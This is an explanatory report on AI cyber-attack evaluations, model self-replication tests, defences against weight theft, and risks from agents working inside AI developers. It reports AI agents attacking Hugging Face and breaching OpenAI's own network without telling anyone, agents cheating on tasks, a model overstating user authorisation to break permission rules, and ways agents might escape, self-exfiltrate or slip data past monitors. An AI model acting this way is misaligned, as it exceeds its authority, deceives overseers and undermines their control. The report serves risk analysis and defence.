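To pass, an agent must retrieve the flag by using the flaw it was given. A separate AI judge reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent used that flaw. On 58 attempts that human experts had also labelled, one judge model agreed with the experts on all 58 and another on 56. OpenAI's agents expected this check, but OpenAI's own version of the test lacked it.

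With the models' safeguards and the software's standard defences both switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 per cent). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and the other four models each succeeded on 15 or fewer.

A real attacker has to find a flaw as well as exploit it, and the agents sometimes found flaws without being asked. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags, 69 of them through a flaw other than the one provided. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. Wang and colleagues did not count the flags retrieved through other flaws as successes, but they are evidence of an ability to find flaws, which the main score does not measure.

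Standard defences that are already in wide use stopped most of the attacks, but not all of them. When the researchers switched these defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved, the number solved fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview, from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5 and from 54 to 3 for GPT-5.4.

These scores date from May 2026, and newer models do much better. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on the model of that name, gives the model's ExploitGym score as 42.4 per cent, or about 380 tasks. The comparison is rough because results depend on the time limit and other settings. Mythos Preview, for instance, was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the limit to six hours.

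GPT-6 Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as another test of developing complete attacks from a given flaw. But noze reports only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The lower score is probably the better guide, because some of the older flaws may have been in the models' training data and a careful developer will have patched them. It is still high for an attacker who may need only one or two attacks to work.

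### Attacking a whole network

Breaking into a company usually takes many steps, and an agent that is good at each of them can still lose track of the overall attack. This is one reason AISI began building cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives as reasons that single challenges were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

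In these ranges, AISI's experts arrange machines, services and flaws into a chain. The agent typically starts with some access to the network and has to work out the rest. It solves the range only if it reaches the end of the chain.

The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, was the first range that any model solved. It takes a person around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 later finished it in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A later version of Mythos Preview solved it in six of ten attempts and was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system (*Claude Mythos Solves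 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small and vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access to them. The test range had no defenders or defensive tools, and actions that would set off alerts carried no penalty.

There was also some doubt that the agent was worth its cost. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500, because most attempts failed. He thought a human expert could do the job reliably in 14 hours for $1,750 to $2,625. At the same hourly rates, 20 hours of the expert's work would cost $2,500 to $3,800, so the two probably cost about the same, though that comparison held for roughly seven months.

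### The December 2026 result

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range. The range simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than the earlier ranges did. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

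The biggest change from The Last Ones is that AISI tried to build a secure network instead of planting a way through. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose of the range was to test whether an agent could find a route the designers had missed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. AISI thought it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

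| Range | Planted route | Model | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not stated | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
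| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78 per cent. At a rate of 78 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At Bowley's hourly rates, $168 buys roughly an hour of a human expert's time, and it is well below the $1,000 that RAND allows for a single operation by an amateur.

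Long attacks exaggerate differences between models, so going from no successes to all successes may reflect a smaller gain in skill than it appears to. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a single failure ends it. An agent that gets each step right 94 per cent of the time will finish about 16 per cent of its runs, while one with a 99 per cent success rate per step will finish about 74 per cent. The effect is weaker for real agents because they can retry. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol was probably closer to solving Zero Energy than its score suggests. The Decoder reported that it had nearly completed The Last Ones.

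AISI was more struck by how the Astra models worked. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. An agent that only applied familiar methods would be much less of a threat to a developer with good routine security.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the models' cyber safeguards were off. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they in effect began with a foothold inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately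 from those that start inside.

The error makes the result weaker evidence about an outsider's chances. It matters less for an agent that already works inside a developer's systems, since that agent starts with a foothold.

The test was also harder because the agents had no internet access. AISI's network was small and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer mistakes to exploit. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

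### Copying a model to another machine

A self-replication test measures whether an agent can break into a machine and set up a working AI model there. This requires both hacking and the skills that a rogue deployment would need. The fullest published example is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues), which Palisade Research released in May 2026.

The agent gets one set of instructions to break into a particular server and install a copy of the model and its software. Nobody helps it after that. The attempt succeeds if the new copy answers requests.

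Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not copy themselves, because only their developers have the weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of an open model from the Chinese Qwen family to install instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Open-weight models did copy themselves, and the most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, managed it in 33 per cent of attempts using a single data-centre chip.

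These rates leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. That matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. Counting those refusals, it succeeded in about 15 per cent of its runs.

Success rates rose quickly between model generations. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, while a successor released nine months later succeeded in 81 per cent. OpenAI's models went from 0 per cent with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4, released seven months later.

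In another experiment, the researchers started one copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, but this was a single demonstration. In a controlled version with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first machine to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third.

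The targets were much easier to break into than anything a frontier developer would run. Each had one simple flaw, no layers of defence, and a chip that could run the model. Most machines on the internet have no such chip. A developer's data centre has many, so an agent would have less trouble finding suitable hardware there, but it would have to get past stronger security.

On these easy targets, the agents often had more trouble with later steps than with breaking in. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64 per cent of attempts, but the agent it assigned to do the copying found the model files in only 26 per cent. Better general competence would prevent many of these failures, which may be why the rates rose so quickly. The experiment also provides no evidence about whether a model would try to replicate without instructions, or about how it would get closed weights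 out of a guarded system.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Critical is the highest rating. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
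- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level below Critical. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out the Critical level. By 17 November it had stated that both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold. AISI thinks its results support the rating, mainly under the second definition, because the agents found their own way through a network that its designers had tried to secure.

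The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to "successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with the eleven successes out of eleven on Zero Energy. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations set different standards for what counts as hardened. AISI's network followed many good security practices, but with nobody on duty it was not as secure as a well-run company could make it.

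The rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, so it doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get from it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists.

These protections reduce the danger from people who rent the model. They would do little to stop a stolen copy, or an agent that its developer is running with the safeguards off, as OpenAI was in July. The rating also does not measure motive. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High, and it still took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

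Open-weight models may eventually make the safeguards matter less. The Decoder reported that the best of them were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, an open model could solve it around the middle of 2027. When AISI published an earlier comparison, it cautioned that the gap did not predict whether open models would match the jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

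### Would it work against a real developer?

The Zero Energy result makes it likely that the best agents, with their safeguards off, could get from a foothold to the sensitive parts of many well-designed company networks if nobody intervened. It is much weaker evidence that they could do this against a developer whose staff are watching for intruders.

How much the staff would help depends on how fast they act. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, so a team that investigates alerts within an hour and can cut off a machine or cancel a credential would have plenty of time to respond. OpenAI and Hugging Face both responded much more slowly than that in the summer.

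An agent that could avoid setting off alerts would not have to hurry. AISI's ranges give an agent no reason to be quiet, so they don't measure how well it can hide or how much hiding would slow it down. On Irregular's evasion test, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Between the same two models, scores rose from 94 to 100 per cent for attacking simulated networks and from 85 to 100 for finding and exploiting flaws. These results come from one company and do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, but they suggest that agents have improved at breaking in but not at hiding. If so, a watchful security team would help more than the range results imply.

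Stealth matters more to some attackers than to others. An attacker needs time to steal weights or keep a rogue deployment running, but might wreck a training run or copy a research idea before anyone responds. Zero Energy is therefore more worrying for sabotage and research secrets than for weights or compute.

Stealth also determines how useful cheap attempts are. RAND allows a criminal syndicate up to $1 million for one operation, enough for about 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers can profit from AI agents even if very few attempts succeed, but they are describing a criminal who spreads attempts across thousands of victims. Against a single developer, every failed attempt that somebody notices makes the next one harder, because the staff can close that route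 and start looking for others.

A developer's systems would also be less familiar to an agent, which could not have studied the company's cloud services, thousands of users or in-house software in training. The lower scores on recent flaws suggest that unfamiliarity makes agents less effective. But a larger, more complex network has more places where its defenders could make a mistake, and the Astra models performed well on a network that was new to them.

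Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less sophisticated than those in tests. In September, Martin reported that security agencies had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. By November, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none used a new weakness. This is reassuring for a developer that does the basics well, but it may only reflect which models the attackers could get, since the NCSC pointed to cheap open models and illegally resold access. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

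An agent that fails on a cyber range may still be able to break into a real developer's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but at Hugging Face it had advantages the range did not offer, including exposed credentials and hundreds of other agents to work with. A frontier developer could also have exposed credentials without knowing it.

The most direct evidence would come from letting agents attack a realistic copy of a frontier developer's network while the developer's security team defended it. No published test of this kind appears to exist. Developers may have run some privately, and would have good reason to withhold results that exposed their weaknesses.

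The nearest published equivalent is a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several frontier models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed the work and the aim was defence, so the exercise provides little evidence of what an agent could do alone. But AISI specialises in AI and security, and its staff had not noticed the impersonation flaw before.

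## How hard is it to steal model weights?

A thief who breaks into a developer's network still has to reach the weights, get the files out before anyone stops the transfer, and find machines that can run the model.

### Reaching the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic described its defences against weight theft. An intruder might start from an employee's laptop or phone, a software supplier, an office or a cloud service. None of these normally gives access to the weights, so the intruder then needs to gain more permissions.

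Weights are easier to lock away than most valuable files because, as RAND points out, most uses don't require free access to the whole file. A company can therefore put the weights behind an interface that lets programs run the model but makes the file hard to copy.

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls make it less likely that taking over one employee's account will expose the weights. By April 2026, Anthropic also rejected sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so that stolen credentials would not work from a thief's own machines. OpenAI added encryption and other protections for the weights of GPT-6 Astra in August, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging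 Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

Using a model without permission is much easier than obtaining its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's document of the same name, describes an April incident in which contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the contractors never had the weights, they could not use the models after that.

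Anthropic's controls are not designed to stop states that use new methods of attack, or insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. The company says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. It has also redacted caveats about six of its ten main controls, so outsiders can't judge how large the gaps are.

Developers also have to trust the companies that host their models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon or Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, but at great business and reputational risk. That risk is probably a strong deterrent for the companies, but it is a weaker one for a single employee recruited by a government.

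### Why file size helps the defender

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) points out that weights can leave a data centre only on a storage device that somebody carries out or through the internet connection. If guards and searches make carrying them out too risky, the thief has to send terabytes over a connection that the defender controls.

AI developers have an advantage over most victims of data theft because model weights are much larger than emails or source code. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes that developers limit the total amount of data leaving the servers that run their models. Even an intruder who controlled all of those servers could not send data out faster than the limit allowed. Enforcing the limit is also simpler than keeping every server secure.

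A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the amount customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights take up a terabyte. At those sizes, if the limit equals normal traffic, stealing the weights takes at least a day.

One day is a worst case because it assumes the thief uses the entire allowance. A commenter on the post points out that somebody would surely notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. But a real limit also needs some slack for busy periods, which a thief could use. Another commenter estimates that the weights and the daily output of a single data centre are each between 1 and 10 terabytes, so the theft could take several times more or less than a day.

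Developers can lower the limit by reducing the amount of legitimate data they send out. Greenblatt notes that customers' questions travel into the data centre, not out of it, and that a model's discarded drafts and much of its reasoning can stay inside. Developers can also compress the answers using a small language model that they don't mind losing. Copies of it run inside and outside the data centre and predict each next word. The more predictable a word is, the less data the servers need to send to identify it.

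*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the paper behind the worked example, tested this on real conversations between users and chatbots. Compression with a general language model would extend the minimum time from one day to about five, or to about ten with versions of the model adapted to particular topics. The customer receives exactly the same text in either case.

In a more radical version, a small model outside the boundary writes an answer, asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions, and revises its answer using the replies, so the large model sends out only ten bits. If this worked reliably, the minimum time to steal the weights would rise to about 250 days. But it closed only 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones, so it isn't ready for use.

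Limits on outgoing data work best for services that produce only text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., January 2026) estimates that a user who also receives images, half an hour of audio and half an hour of video a day would need nearly 40,000 times as much data as one who reads ten pages of text. It suggests physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble and send the final output, so that the model servers can keep a tight limit. The paper's main finding is that thieves could compress the weights far more than researchers had thought, which weakens the protection that file size provides.

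Greenblatt guessed there was a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody could steal the weights without getting past physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful line of defence. He isn't a security expert, and he thought much would depend on figures that only the developers have.

By May 2025, Anthropic had put preliminary limits on outbound data in place, which it called experimental. It hoped eventually to lower them enough that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. In April 2026, it claimed only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which has helped it detect and respond to other attacks.

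### How much is a delay worth?

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes thefts by their speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, while one that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to notice and respond. If a theft takes many months, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the theft is complete.

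Even 200 days is a long time for a thief who only wants to save money. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, it will fall about fourfold in that time (13^(200/365) ≈ 4.1).

A delay also helps only if somebody is looking for the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so the chance of completing a theft that takes T days is (1 − p)^T. They set p at 0.1 per cent, assuming that a careful thief would keep it low. At that rate, even a theft lasting several months would probably succeed. They call the 0.1 per cent figure highly situational, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic closely should do much better.

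### Checking the traffic that gets through

An upload limit caps how much data leaves but doesn't check its contents, so an intruder who controls a server might try to hide parts of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. In 2024, Karvonen proposed having another language model check the answers and flag any to which it assigns unusually low probability. This takes little compute, but Rinberg and colleagues think a capable attacker could still get too much data past it.

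The paper's own method relies on a model's answers being largely reproducible. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one at random. A starting number called a seed determines the random choices. If another machine runs the same model with the same question and seed, it should produce nearly the same answer. Small differences remain because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they organise the work.

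The system keeps a record of each question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of these records and calculates how likely it is that the model really produced each token. It flags any token that is too unlikely, and the security team investigates significant discrepancies. The check takes much less compute than generating the answer again, because a model can process existing text about three to ten times as fast as it can generate new text.

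To avoid being caught, an intruder then has to hide data within the small variations that an honest server's answers could also contain, which leaves room for very little. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models. On the largest, which has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), an intruder could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of daily traffic, this would stretch the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

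The result is promising, but leading models are roughly a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested. The method also assumes that the intruder hasn't compromised the checking server or the records, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to send data out. These are demanding assumptions about a network that an intruder has already broken into. Rinberg and colleagues present the method as one part of a larger system, which they hope could help a developer move from SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale.

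Developers may also adopt the method because it catches software faults that make a model give wrong answers, so it can be useful even to a company that never has an intruder. One of the method's inventors works at Anthropic.

### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights without changing how well the model works.

The first defence makes the weights harder to compress. The researchers trained a small model a little further with a penalty for patterns that compression could use. This made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder, which would barely delay a thief.

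Another defence constantly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could easily undo this for one of the many layers that make up a modern language model, but restoring a whole model seemed much harder. The defence may therefore slow a thief down and force them to use more computing power, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

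The most successful method was a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single data-centre chip. The researchers could still read the label without errors after training the model further, as a thief might do to adapt it. They did not test whether someone who knew about the watermark could remove it.

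A watermark helps a company prove that a stolen model is its own, find out which data centre it was stolen from and take legal action, but it doesn't prevent theft. The company can only read the watermark if it has a copy of the stolen weights. It will probably get one if the thief publishes the weights or sells them widely, but an intelligence agency that runs the model in its own building never has to show them to anyone.

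### When the model is the thief

A model that tries to copy itself out faces the same three stages as an outside thief, but not the same difficulties.

| Stage | Outside thief | Model copying its own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Has to break in and then gain permissions | May already work on the company's systems, but using the weights to think doesn't mean it can read the files |
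| Getting them out | Faces upload limits and network monitoring | Faces the same limits, and monitors may also read its reasoning |
| Running them | May already own suitable hardware | Has to rent or steal hardware, or find somebody to provide it |

File size matters just as much in self-exfiltration, because an upload limit applies no matter who sends the data. Checks on the model's answers may help less. Rinberg and colleagues designed their check to catch a tampered server, and they say it offers no protection if the model itself is designed to reveal its weights.

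In April 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that Mythos Preview would exfiltrate itself. The company considered its weight security, sandboxes and monitoring only a weak reason for confidence, though it thought any single attempt was somewhat unlikely to succeed. It also thought the model wouldn't get many attempts, because staff would probably detect a failed one and add defences. Anthropic relied more on its judgement that the model had no hidden goals that would lead it to try, and on the limited harm the model could do if it succeeded.

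Anthropic thought that if an attempt did happen, it would most likely be because an agent on a long task was recklessly working around an obstacle, and a copy running outside the company happened to help. This resembles the summer's incidents, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents got into the company's own research network.

A copy that escaped would have to buy or steal computing power and avoid detection for a long time. In April, Anthropic considered this near or beyond the limits of what Mythos Preview could do. Models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement is less reassuring about the latest ones. Even a failed escape could be harmful, because a copy left on a poorly protected server would be easier for someone else to steal.

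Upload limits would not stop a rogue deployment inside the company, because it requires no large transfer. Greenblatt thinks unmonitored use of a hacked data centre would be considerably less bad than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems.

### Why the same defences don't protect research secrets

Upload limits do almost nothing to protect research secrets, because even a large body of code is tiny compared with the weights of a frontier model. A limit that delayed the theft of a model's weights by months would still let someone send out a description of a new training method almost instantly.

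Some secrets can leave a company without passing through a network. RAND gives the example of a model's architecture, which an engineer could memorize. Many more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights, including researchers who look for improvements and engineers who make the model run efficiently. A company can require two people to approve any copying of the weights because it happens rarely, but it could hardly require this every time a researcher opened a document.

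Forensic watermarks don't help against the theft of methods, because a rival that learns a method will write its own code and train its own model. Better protection for weights may therefore lead thieves who can train frontier models to steal secret methods instead.

In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

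### What hardware does a stolen model need?

An attacker who steals a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 models have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates that a model with 3 trillion parameters would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes, depending on how precisely each parameter is stored. That is more than a single data-centre chip can hold in memory, so the attacker needs several chips with fast connections between them.

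This is still far less hardware than it takes to train such a model. One or several well-equipped servers might be enough for a few users. Running thousands of agents at once, or training the stolen model much further, would take considerably more.

States and large technology companies could use data centres they already own, so this stage would hardly slow them down. Others would probably have to rent from a cloud company. Cloud companies don't usually inspect what their customers run, but they can check who the customers are and close an account if a developer warns them about a theft. Using smuggled chips avoids those checks, but the chips are expensive and need a building, power and skilled staff. A criminal group might find it easier to sell the weights to somebody who already has all this.

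An escaped model would be in the weakest position to obtain hardware, since it would start with no money, premises or legal identity. A human thief can store the files until hardware becomes available, but a copied model can do nothing until somebody or something starts it. If the weights became public, neither would need to find hardware, because anyone who already had it could run the model.

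## What if the agent already works inside the developer?

An agent that works for an AI developer already has much of the access an outside thief would need to gain. How much harm it could do depends largely on what its work requires it to reach.

### What agents do inside AI companies

Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that the company used agents running Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, for research, model training, security and product safeguards. A person directed some of these agents but not others. Anthropic uses its frontier models internally before it releases them, so its own systems are among the first that a new model can affect.

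Some models are used only inside the company that developed them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it calls Model 2 and considers slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview even though it is the later model, so the test is probably a rough measure.

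This kind of work requires access similar to an insider's. An agent can't repair training code without reading it, or test the repair without starting a job on the company's machines. Ordinary agents therefore have some access to two of the developer's three main assets, its research secrets and its compute. The third, model weights, is easier to keep from them because an agent can do most of this work without being able to copy the weight files.

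In its February report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review everything they produce. At the other extreme, where models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it considers sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on how closely the company monitors them.

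Anthropic has been moving towards the second extreme. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. It based this on extensive non-public data, though Anthropic had the right to redact the review.

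### How an agent differs from a human insider

In 2025 Anthropic compared a misaligned agent to a trusted colleague who begins to work against the company. It knew of no real cases at the time. The comparison is useful because companies have long dealt with disloyal employees, but several of the usual protections work differently on agents.

A developer can vet a model far more thoroughly than an employer can vet an applicant. It can put copies of the model in thousands of invented situations, read their reasoning, and rerun a situation from the moment something went wrong. Anthropic vetted Opus 4.6 with simulated scenarios, outside testers, a period of monitored trial use, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works.

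But a new model has no track record, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Training can also teach a model to do well on the assessment without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had Claude review the August risk assessment, and according to thezvi, Claude raised a version of this concern.

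Unlike employees, who differ in character, copies of one model have the same weights and are likely to share the same faults. Rare misbehaviour also adds up when a model is used heavily. When Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 internally, its monitoring caught the model occasionally breaking permission rules, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses from the model), but a company that generated a million completions a day could still see up to 100 such cases daily.

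The similarity between copies also helps the company. One agent's misconduct is evidence about all the others, and staff can withdraw or retrain the whole model, which would be impossible with a human workforce.

An agent could act faster than a human insider. Linwei Ding took most of a year to copy documents from Google, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to get through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Agents can also pool what they learn, as OpenAI's did on their message board.

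A human conspirator has to worry that a colleague will report the plan. OpenAI's agents provided no such protection, since none of them told a human about the attack on Hugging Face.

**Legal deterrence.** Ding got a fairly short prison sentence and lost his career at Google. An agent has no money to forfeit and can't be imprisoned. A developer can shut it down or retrain it, but that threat may not deter an agent focused only on its current task. Developers therefore have to rely more on restricting agents' access and monitoring what they do.

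AI developers have more freedom to restrict and monitor agents than employees. A company can give an agent access to a single project for an hour and record everything it does. Employees would find those conditions hard to work under, and many would object.

### How far did OpenAI's agents get inside OpenAI?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not begin with insider-like access, but they got into OpenAI's own systems anyway.

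On 26 June, agents compromised the internal service that supplied their software packages. Staff missed the significance of alerts on 27 June and 5 July. By 19 July, 23 days after the first compromise, agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

Nobody has reported that the agents copied any model weights, but it is less clear whether they could have. An administrator can usually control what runs on a cluster's machines, but that control would expose weights only if the cluster held them in a form the agents could copy. The outside investigators did not examine how far the breach extended, so the public has only OpenAI's account of its extent.

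More monitoring would not have fixed this by itself, because OpenAI already had the alerts and failed to understand what they meant.

The episode is an imperfect guide to ordinary agents. OpenAI had turned off many safeguards for the test and given the agents hacking tasks, whereas an agent that fixes bugs has most of its safeguards on and little reason to attack anything. But the bug-fixing agent may already have some of the access that the test agents had to break in to get.

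### Could agents start a rogue deployment?

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, METR published an assessment of whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models.

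METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) divides the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings in the form of a knowledge graph, gives some of the figures:

- **Means.** The agents could complete tasks that take a person more than two days, which was about as much as METR's tests could measure. On an evaluation of their skill at subversion they scored about 72 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for human experts.
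- **Motive.** METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. When agents succeeded at hard tasks, they had cheated in 16 per cent of cases.
- **Opportunity.** In artificial scenarios, monitoring caught more than 80 per cent of attempts.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. A robust deployment is one that would survive a company's efforts to find it and shut it down.

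The evidence on motive is the hardest to interpret. Calculating a rate from the 44 incidents would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Cheating on a task is also very different from wanting to run without supervision. But METR claimed only that a motive was plausible, and a cheating agent could start extra copies of itself simply because it expected them to help with the task.

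In July, OpenAI's agents came close to METR's definition of a rogue deployment. They did not quite meet it, because OpenAI had started them and knew they were running, though it did not know what they were doing together. They were also fragile, since the attack faltered once many of them had stopped running, and nothing suggests they had prepared for this. Both facts fit METR's conclusion fairly well, although the agents weren't trying to last beyond their test.

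METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust as models improved. The agents it assessed are now about nine months old, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the reassuring part of its conclusion is the most likely to be out of date.

### Anthropic's estimate of the risk

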